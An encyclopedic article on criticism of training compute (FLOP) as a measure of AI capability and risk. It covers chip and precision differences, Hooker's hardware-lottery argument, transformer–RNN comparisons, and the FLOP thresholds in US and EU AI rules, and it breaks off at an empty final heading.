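# Criticism of "compute" as a measure of AI capability and risk

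## What "compute" counts: operations, chips, energy, money and access

In AI, "compute" means computing power, either the amount of work computers have done or their capacity to do it. Developers need it to train AI models and to run them. Over the past decade, researchers, investors and lawmakers have come to treat the amount of compute as the best single indicator of how capable an AI system is and how dangerous it might be. The European Union and several American states have written amounts of compute into their AI laws, and the United States restricts exports of the chips that supply it.

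Critics argue that counts of arithmetic operations are a poor measure of AI capability and risk, and that the usefulness of a unit of computing depends on having suitable algorithms. The computer scientist Sara Hooker developed the latter point in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020). Critics also object that the word "compute" is ambiguous. "The company doubled its compute" may refer to operations, chips, electricity, dollars or access to somebody else's data centre, and one of these can double without the others.

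### Counting operations

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a movable decimal point. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The two differ as distance and speed do, but many writers spell them "FLOPs" and "FLOPS", and policy papers propose limits on both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan for halting large training runs, mentions figures of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a run. A cluster running continuously at the speed limit would reach the limit on the total in about 28 hours.

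Training compute is the total FLOP spent producing a model. Inference compute is the FLOP spent running the finished model, and a developer can raise it to get better answers, for instance by letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning. For language models a rule of thumb gives training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. As each token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about 4N more. Meta's Llama 3.1 model of 2024 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (4.05×10¹¹) × (1.56×10¹³) ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported. Running the trained model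 takes only the first 2N FLOP per token, so its inference compute equals its training compute once users have put about 47 trillion tokens through it, three times as many as it was trained on.

N in the formula should count only the parameters a model uses on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so using the larger number gives a training compute 18 times too high.

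Compute became the favoured variable partly because of Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that exploit more computation had ended up beating methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then presented scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss (roughly, how badly it predicts text) from its training compute, size and data. In their fit, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Training compute also had a practical advantage, because a developer or regulator can estimate it as 6ND before the model exists but can test the model's abilities only afterwards.

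### One training run in several units

One example is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that recurs in American AI law. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, has a rated peak of about 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Training runs fall well short of that peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Meta reported that its H100s reached 38% to 43% of peak while training Llama 3, so 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip is a fair assumption.

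At that speed the run takes 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds, or roughly 70 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling, the electricity comes to about 100 gigawatt-hours. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour the bill is about $140 million. Each of these answers rests on an assumption that can change while the number of operations stays at 10²⁶:

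| Assumption | Chip-hours | Days on 100,000 chips | Electricity | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 69 million | 29 | 97 GWh | $139 million |
| Chips reach 3×10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 93 million | 39 | 130 GWh | $185 million |
| 8-bit numbers at twice the speed | 35 million | 14 | 49 GWh | $69 million |
| Rent of $4 an hour | 69 million | 29 | 97 GWh | $278 million |

The 8-bit row is the strongest evidence that the FLOP is not a fixed unit. An 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation each count as one FLOP, although they are different amounts of arithmetic. An H100's rated speed doubles when it uses 8-bit numbers instead of the more precise 16-bit ones. Real runs gain less than that because some steps still need the more precise format.

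Money is an even looser measure of compute. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, which was 2.8 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure covers one training run and, as DeepSeek stated in its report, excludes earlier research and experiments, so it is little guide to what a rival would have to spend to arrive at the same model.

### Chips that differ in kind

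These conversions still treat chips as differing only in speed, but Nvidia's H20 differs in other ways too. Nvidia designed it for China, to stay under the export limits that the United States set in October 2023. The rules scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers, and the main limit was 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800, while the H20, with a peak of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores about 2,370. The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing speed, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly seven times as long on it.

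The H20 has a memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read stored numbers, of 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Bandwidth governs how fast a model generates text. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each occupies one byte. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes. An H100 can do that at most 48 times a second and an H20 57 times. The arithmetic for the token would take the H100 less than a tenth of a millisecond, but the reading takes 21 milliseconds, so nearly all of the chip's processing speed goes unused.

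Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. On the same figures, ignoring the extra memory each conversation needs, the H20 reaches the limit of its processing speed at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 300. A busy H100 therefore far outperforms a busy H20, so which chip supplies "more compute" depends on the load. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of arithmetic intensity, the ratio of arithmetic to memory operations, and identify the connections between chips as a further bottleneck.

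American export policy has since expanded beyond processing speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. It relented that summer. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule allowed case-by-case licensing for chips below set limits on both processing performance and memory bandwidth.

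### Capacity sold, owned and used

Calculating the world's total compute means adding different kinds of chips together, usually by converting them to "H100 equivalents", which rate each chip against Nvidia's H100. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, with a power demand above 10 gigawatts. A chip's rating depends on which speed is compared. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100 by processing speed, but 1.2 by the speed at which it reads data from memory.

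Growth rates also depend on what is counted. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has risen faster, by about 3.3-fold a year, based on the seven-month doubling time in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record can grow faster than the market if companies gather more of their chips in one place, so neither rate can be used to estimate the other.

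Epoch AI keeps separate databases of chips sold, owned and used. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents the third as a way to find out who works with the hardware. Ownership data does not show this because some leading developers rent most of their capacity from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A figure for "global AI compute" is therefore a poor guide to how much the leading laboratories have, and their share can grow even if the total stays the same.

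The first detailed disclosures of how developers use their compute came in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The share spent on serving customers therefore appears to have shrunk even as sales rose, though the two sources may categorize spending differently.

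Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) offered compute allocation as one of three indicators that the public could follow. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety research. Within the part of that work that AI carries out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called the estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. It also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. A team that studies a model's behaviour may use few chips but many hours of thought, so safety may account for more than 6% of the research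 effort, though the compute figure doesn't show how much more.

The formula 6ND also leaves out research compute, because the experiments that lead up to a model are not part of its final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats the compute used to find out which ideas work as a separate input. Tadepalli borrows a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by 37%, even if no single training run got any bigger.

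### Price and access

Many people outside the laboratories first encounter compute as a sum of money, but the published figures vary. Two articles about the same Anthropic filing gave different numbers. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) used the figure in its title, while Downing's headline gave $800 billion in chip contracts. The capital spending of the large cloud companies, nearly $700 billion for 2026, is no better as a measure of compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that part of it pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

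Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) give the fullest critique of the price of compute in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*. They directly challenge Sutton, who expected general methods to win because computation keeps getting cheaper. They show that demand for compute grew faster than its price fell, so the gains came from spending more. In 2013 a notable model needed about as much computing as a games console does in a day. By 2020 the largest needed more than the biggest supercomputer could do in a day. Cheaper operations did not reduce spending because developers bought more of them, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox.

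Critics also argue that many tasks don't need large models. On tables of business data, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. On tasks such as outlining organs in medical images, performance levels off as models grow. This is good evidence against buying the largest model for every job. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose systems, because performance on a task with a natural ceiling will level off even if larger models keep improving at other tasks.

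Varoquaux and colleagues' claim that the growth is unsustainable has not so far come true financially. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) acknowledges that recent growth demands exponentially more capital but concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Whether AI's energy use seems large also depends on the unit. Epoch AI estimates that AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, but that one chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds. Varoquaux and colleagues would answer that the number of queries is the problem.

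The cost of compute limits who can develop large models. Varoquaux and colleagues argue that costs of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars per model shut out university laboratories and leave start-ups dependent on a few cloud companies, which are often also their investors. Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West made a related argument earlier in the AI Now Institute's "Computational Power and AI" (2023). They describe compute as a stack of chips, software and data centres in which one or a few firms dominate key points, including Nvidia in chip design and TSMC in chip manufacture. Consistent with these arguments, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) later reported that the performance of the leading company-owned AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones.

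The location of chips also matters. In "Compute North vs. Compute South" (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins surveyed where the largest cloud companies rent out AI chips. They sorted countries into those that host chips fit for training, those whose chips are more suited to running finished models, and "compute deserts" with none. In a 2025 paper on "compute sovereignty", they also asked which countries' companies own the data centres and which countries' companies make the chips. A government can have plenty of computing capacity on its soil but little control over it if foreign companies own the data centres and make the chips.

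Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, found only a weak link between the hardware used for a paper and its citations. They studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and, for each paper that gave enough detail, measured hardware as the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the most hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of the total in each year but only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in hardware went with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank, and hardware explained almost none of the variation in rank between papers.

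The study counts eight chips the same whether they ran for an hour or a month, a limitation its authors acknowledge. Only 38.5% of the papers reported both the type and the number of chips. Researchers who lacked the hardware to finish a project do not appear in the proceedings, so the result does not refute the complaint about access.

### The case for a single unit

Defenders of FLOP can accept most of these criticisms and still want to count operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues take this position, regarding memory speed and the links between chips as useful for detailed analysis but too complex and variable to be a clear trigger for regulation. A total in FLOP stays the same when the price of renting chips falls, or when a company moves its work from Nvidia's chips to Google's, and an auditor can estimate it from two numbers. A common unit is useful because it leaves out the differences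 that critics want to include.

The size of the errors also supports those who defend compute as a measure. The rows in the table above differ by less than a factor of three in chip-hours, whereas the computing power behind the top models grew 1.5 billion times over fourteen years, according to a figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues take from Epoch AI. Differences in precision and utilisation are negligible on that scale, and a historian of AI can safely leave them out.

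Regulators can tolerate less error, because near a fixed legal threshold a factor of two decides which developers have duties. The defence is also harder to apply to capacity than to training runs, because the H20 can rank ahead of the H100 or far behind it, depending on the measure. Proposals to audit capacity have had to account for these differences. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every workload in chip-hours, by type of chip, and then weight the types before adding them up, so a company's reported total would depend on the weights.

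## 2020: Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery"

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, coined the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. A chip that runs today's language models quickly may be slow at some other kind of AI, so anyone who weights one type of chip against another has to assume a particular kind of work. If Hooker is right, an amount of compute is a guide to what one family of methods can do on existing machines, but a poor guide to what other methods might have done.

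### Why researchers ignored hardware

Machine learning researchers mostly ignore hardware, although it helps determine which of their ideas work. Hooker gives an economic explanation. For decades chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and the performance of ordinary microprocessors rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010. A company that built a chip for one task could expect the next generation of general-purpose chips to outperform it. Developing a new chip also cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years. AI researchers could not influence any of this, so they treated hardware as a given.

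An idea then succeeded only if hardware, software and algorithm happened to fit together. Hooker calls this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line about happy families, because an idea fails if a single ingredient is missing. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main principles about a century later.

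General-purpose chips no longer improve as fast as they did, and neural networks are profitable enough to justify chips designed for them, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips make mainstream research cheaper, but anyone with an unusual idea now gives up a larger speed advantage to pursue it. Hooker adds that a chip pays for itself only if its intended use lasts more than three years, so designers build for models that are already established.

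### Neural networks on the wrong chips

Hooker's main example is the long neglect of deep neural networks. She dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963 and its reinvention to 1976 and 1988. Backpropagation calculates how each parameter should change to reduce a network's errors. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters, appeared in 1982, and researchers combined them with backpropagation in 1989. Most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until the 2010s.

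She blames the delay largely on the CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer. A CPU exchanges data with memory through a single narrow channel, known as the von Neumann bottleneck. Neural networks consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which need a great deal of data at once, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. A few companies built parallel machines in the 1980s, but most were better suited to logic programming, and the later neural-network chips had no consumer market to pay for them. The solution was the graphics processing unit (GPU), developed for video games, which performs the same simple operation on many numbers at once. Researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s.

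Hooker illustrates the difference with two experiments. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to pick out cats from unlabelled images. Hooker writes that another group did the same a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs, but this understates the second system. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes three servers, each with two four-core processors and four GPUs, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. The contrast is still large, since the Google system used 1,000 machines and both systems trained networks of more than a billion parameters in a few days.

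Ranking the two systems by FLOP/s would have put them in the wrong order. If each CPU core had a peak of 10 billion operations per second, a modest figure for the time, the Google cluster had 1.6×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Coates and colleagues put each of their GPUs at about 10¹² FLOP/s with well-written code, so the twelve together had less than a tenth as much. The GPUs kept up because they wasted far less of their computing capacity. The network between the servers helped, because over ordinary Ethernet a GPU that needed milliseconds to process an image would have waited seconds for data from other machines.

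The algorithm also had to change. The first version ran at 300 billion operations per second on GPUs capable of more than a trillion. Each neuron took input from only a small patch of the image, so the calculation was scattered. Coates and colleagues changed the network so that blocks of neurons shared a patch, which turned the work into a series of ordinary matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 and 900 billion operations per second. An amount of compute therefore means little unless we also know the chip and the algorithm.

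Defenders of FLOP can reply that this example concerns capacity. The two networks were about the same size, so by a rule like 6ND, training them took roughly the same number of operations, whatever machines they ran on. Another result from Coates and colleagues is harder to answer. They trained a network six times larger, with 11 billion parameters, but its best cat-detecting neuron classified only 69% of test images correctly, compared with 73% for the smaller network. They concluded that networks of that size might need new algorithms.

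### Programming languages and capsule networks

Software can also determine which research ideas succeed. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers worked mostly in LISP and Prolog, two programming languages suited to logical expressions and therefore to symbolic AI, in which people write knowledge as rules. Neural networks were cumbersome to build in either language, and good tools for them became common only in the 2000s. Hooker infers that symbolic AI owed some of its popularity to these languages. That is plausible, but symbolic AI also influenced LISP, which John McCarthy designed with it in mind in the late 1950s.

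Hooker's contemporary example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017 that replaces single-number neurons with small groups of numbers. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, used them to show how AI software had come to favour familiar operations. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Software for those chips depends on a small set of hand-tuned routines, and an operation outside the set needs a new routine. Tools that write such routines automatically were unreliable. In one test, a tool searched for an hour, and its routine for an ordinary image-processing step was still eight times too slow. The best way Barham and Isard found to run capsules was to build them from standard operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

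Capsule networks may have failed even on suitable hardware. *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) disputed their supposed advantage in robustness. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues attributed their failure to the design itself and questioned whether they build the hierarchy of object parts they were meant to build. Hooker had claimed only that specialised chips made it expensive to find out whether capsules were the future of computer vision. The later papers are consistent with that claim, but they also show that researchers could test an idea poorly suited to the available hardware and reject it on its merits.

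### What scaling curves leave out

Hooker's argument matters to the use of compute as a variable because each scaling law describes only one approach. Kaplan and colleagues fitted theirs to transformers, the design behind almost all large language models, so their curve shows how much better a transformer gets with more compute. It doesn't show how well another approach would have done with the same resources and years of tuning. Researchers also measure scaling over a wide range of compute only for approaches that already look promising. An idea that runs slowly on GPUs is tested only in small experiments, and if the results are mediocre, nobody pays for larger ones.

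This gap matters little for short-term forecasts, because predicting what the current approach will do with ten times the compute requires only that approach's scaling curve. It matters more for the claim that compute itself produces capability, or that nobody could match the leading laboratories without a similar amount of it.

### The dispute with Sutton

Sutton's "bitter lesson" explains much of the same history differently, arguing that neural networks needed enough cheap computation rather than the right kind. The 2012 experiment partly supports this, because 16,000 CPU cores did train the network. CPUs would probably have been sufficient eventually, at greater expense. Large collections of labelled images also became available only around 2009, so better chips in 1990 might not have been enough. Hooker concedes that it is hard to establish whether an idea would have succeeded on different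 hardware.

Sutton's cases, however, compare general methods with methods built on human knowledge, so they don't test Hooker's claim, which also covers general methods that suit different machines. Computation also wasn't always interchangeable in his examples, since he mentions that the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 used special hardware. Hooker lists chess as an exception to the general-purpose era because the prestige of beating a human champion attracted corporate sponsors.

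A better objection is that suitability for parallel hardware is itself a merit. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) accepts the idea of a hardware lottery but argues that transformers scale well because they match GPUs closely. An engineer choosing a method for existing chips should count that in its favour. Whether it would also be a merit on other chips depends on what makes the method suitable. Work that divides into many independent pieces would suit almost any large machine, since large machines consist of many processors. The advantage of dense matrix multiplication over irregular calculation owes more to what chipmakers decided to build. Hooker's definition contrasts suitability with superiority but does not separate these two kinds of suitability.

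### The cost of changing chips

Hooker and several co-authors later measured one part of the problem in *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh et al., 2023). They ran more than 60 functions from each of three popular software libraries on a GPU and a TPU. At least some tests failed for 44% of the PyTorch functions on the TPU and 22% of the TensorFlow functions on the GPU. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU, and one sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU. By contrast, 91.8% of functions from JAX, a library designed with TPUs in mind, ran faster on the TPU.

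These figures describe software from 2022 and early 2023. Mince and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests were brief, and start-up delays matter less in real training, which runs for a long time. Still, the figures show that adding GPUs and TPUs together as "H100 equivalents" assumes the owner's programs can use both. Unlike large laboratories, university groups often can't pay engineers to rewrite their code.

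According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), GPUs remain the default largely because of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and the cost of switching away from it. They are preferred even where a rival chip matches or exceeds their raw specifications.

### Transformers and their rivals

Recent experiments allow a more direct test of whether transformers won on merit. Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, especially a type called the LSTM. A recurrent network reads a text in order and updates an internal state after each token:

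hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current token and hₜ₋₁ is the state left by the previous tokens. A step can't start until the one before it finishes, which leaves most of a GPU idle. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared the FLOP that LSTMs and transformers need to reach the same loss, a measure that doesn't depend on processor speed. To match the loss a small transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gap grows to about 350 times. Idle processors cannot explain the gap, because they perform no operations. This result is the best evidence that transformers did not win by hardware fit alone.

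The largest model in the comparison had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 350 comes from extending the curves far beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning to scale transformers. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The hardware lottery could therefore affect even a comparison in FLOP, because the architecture that suited GPUs received most of the tuning.

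In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) computed the states of a recurrent network in parallel instead of one by one. They treated the whole sequence as a system of equations, guessed all the states at once and corrected the guesses together. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than the step-by-step version. This let them train recurrent networks of about 7 billion parameters. An adapted LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a transformer of similar size (lower is better). Mamba2, a newer recurrent design that keeps its updates linear so that GPUs can run them in parallel, did best with 8.62.

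This is good evidence that slow training, and not only poor quality, kept recurrent networks out of use. It doesn't show that the original LSTM would have been competitive, because Danieli and colleagues had to simplify its internal connections to make the method computationally practical, and they borrowed components from Mamba. Their runs were also small, at roughly 6×10²¹ FLOP if they used the customary 20 tokens per parameter, so the ranking could change at larger scales. The result also complicates the measurement of compute, because the parallel method performs more arithmetic than the step-by-step one, which raises its FLOP count even though its training time falls sharply.

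Researchers still design new models around the GPU. *Mixture-of-Depths Attention* (2026) modifies the transformer and reorganizes the calculations to make more use of the GPU's matrix-multiplication units. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that GPUs made the transformer the easiest design to pursue, and proposes combining different structures, as the brain does. The brain's anatomy is a reason to try such a system, but it does not show that the system would outperform a transformer.

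Transformers also fit GPUs less well after training, when memory is often the bottleneck. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) therefore recommends that hardware designers improve the use of memory, "not just FLOPs". A transformer has to read a growing record of the conversation for every new token, while a recurrent network carries forward a state of fixed size. If developers use more of their compute to run models, the recurrent designs that lost on training speed will become more attractive on the same chips.

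## 2023 to 2025: FLOP thresholds in law and the case against them

By 2023 transformers dominated AI so thoroughly that governments began to use training compute to decide which developers to supervise. They adopted compute thresholds, numbers of training FLOP above which a law or policy places duties on a model's developer. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one at 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, and the European Union's AI Act set another at 10²⁵ in 2024. Hooker criticized both thresholds in July 2024.

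### What the thresholds triggered

Under the executive order, a company had to tell the government if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. It also had to report how it protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require companies to run these tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower.

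The AI Act sets a lower threshold and imposes heavier duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data.

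The thresholds affected few models at first. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), knew of no model officially reported above 10²⁶ FLOP and only one above 10²⁵, Inflection-2. Outside estimates put a handful of others above 10²⁵, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. By then she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language-model company Cohere.

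She objected that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but these problems appear far below either threshold. But the Commission had given a reason, quoted in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which was that the capabilities of models above 10²⁵ "are not yet well enough understood". This supports setting the threshold near the largest existing models, but it does not identify any danger that begins there, and it implies that the threshold should move once those models are better understood.

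Hooker also argued that much of what makes a model capable adds little or nothing to its training FLOP. Removing duplicates and low-quality text from the data lets a model reach the same performance with less training. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run by teaching it to follow instructions, connecting it to search engines and other tools, or letting it generate several answers and choose the best. Users can paste whole books into a prompt, so a model could work with sensitive biological data that it never saw in training.

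Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The American threshold is 10 times the European one, so a well-enhanced model just above the European line could match an unenhanced one above the American line. The objection is strongest for inference compute, which is not part of the training total, and weaker for fine-tuning and synthetic data, which a recital in the AI Act says the total should include.

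Predicting which abilities appear at a given scale is hard. Scaling laws predict loss, but regulators want to know when a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Hooker notes that performance on specific tasks often follows irregular curves, and that researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models because each data point requires an expensive training run. She mentions one exception, code generation, which has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

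This uncertainty undermines any claim that danger starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, but it also supports using thresholds to select the largest models for examination, since their abilities are the least known. Heim and Koessler likewise argue that regulators act because such models might be dangerous, not because they are sure of it.

A compute threshold also treats two models trained with equal FLOP alike, even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. This would be a serious flaw in a rule that used FLOP to decide which models to ban, but it matters less in a rule that requires tests, since the tests should reveal the difference. For models with publicly available parameters, capability may matter more than safety training, because users can often remove that training cheaply.

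### How to count the operations

Hooker's technical objection was that the laws did not fully specify how to count FLOP, so developers could choose the count that suited them. One of her examples is the mixture-of-experts model, a design used in DeepSeek-V3, where each token passes through only some groups of parameters, called "experts". A developer could count all the experts or only the active ones.

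Whether the estimate counts only a model's active parameters or all of them can decide whether the law applies. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP with only the active parameters, a third of the AI Act's threshold, and 6.0×10²⁵ with all of them, six times the threshold. The Act's wording seems to support the lower figure, because it refers to the computation "used for" training. Hooker recommends including all the FLOP because performance depends on all the experts, but the lower figure already covers the training of every expert, since different tokens go to different experts.

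FLOP thresholds are harder to apply to low-precision arithmetic. The executive order counted integer and floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained largely with integers might claim to be exempt.

FLOP thresholds are even harder to apply to systems made of several models. If a company trains three models with 6×10²⁴ FLOP each and combines their answers, the system has used 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP, but no single model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold. Hooker found no guidance on whether to add up the models' FLOP, or on how to treat AI agents that call on one another.

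The separate biological threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could keep such data below half of the total and face the general threshold instead. Training one biological model, xTrimoPGLM, had already taken about six times the biological threshold of 10²³ operations, but Hooker saw no sign that the model was more dangerous than its predecessors.

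### Did small models really use less compute?

Hooker's main evidence that the link between compute and performance was weakening came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable parameters. Among models under 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. She also wrote that Cohere's 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 8B easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, and that Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B.

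These comparisons hold the number of parameters steady or compare it between models, but the laws count FLOP, which also depend on the amount of training data. The developers' token counts give the following totals:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9×10²³ FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2×10²³ FLOP |
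| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 2.1×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP |

Llama 3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than BLOOM but used almost twice as much training compute. BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of the customary 20, so it was far too large for its data. Cohere did not publish a token count for Aya 23 8B, but training it on about 8 trillion tokens, roughly half of what Meta used for Llama 3, would have taken as much compute as BLOOM. Aya outperforming BLOOM is therefore good evidence against using parameter counts, but it may not be evidence against using FLOP.

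The leaderboard trend has the same weakness. Llama 3 8B used about 17 times as much training compute as Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama, which Meta trained on 1 trillion tokens in early 2023, though the two models are nearly the same size. Some of the rise in scores must come from that extra training. Some may also come from test questions in the models' training data. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, replaced its tests in June 2024 partly because of signs of such contamination.

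The Falcon comparison holds up better. Falcon 180B used five times as much training compute as Llama 3 8B and nearly twice as much as Gemma 2 27B, another model that Hooker says outperformed it. Falcon was also trained on close to 20 tokens per parameter, so its developers had not wasted compute by making it too large. Hooker gives no scores, though, and "easily" isn't accurate for every test. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Falcon scored about 70% and Llama 3 8B about 67%, according to the developers' own figures. Llama, released seven months after Falcon, did much better on programming problems.

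These comparisons show that a model can outperform one trained with about five times as much compute. A discrepancy of that size matters for models near a threshold but not for those a hundred times below it. All four models fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, so none of the comparisons shows an unregulated model outperforming a regulated one.

### The defence: compute as a first filter

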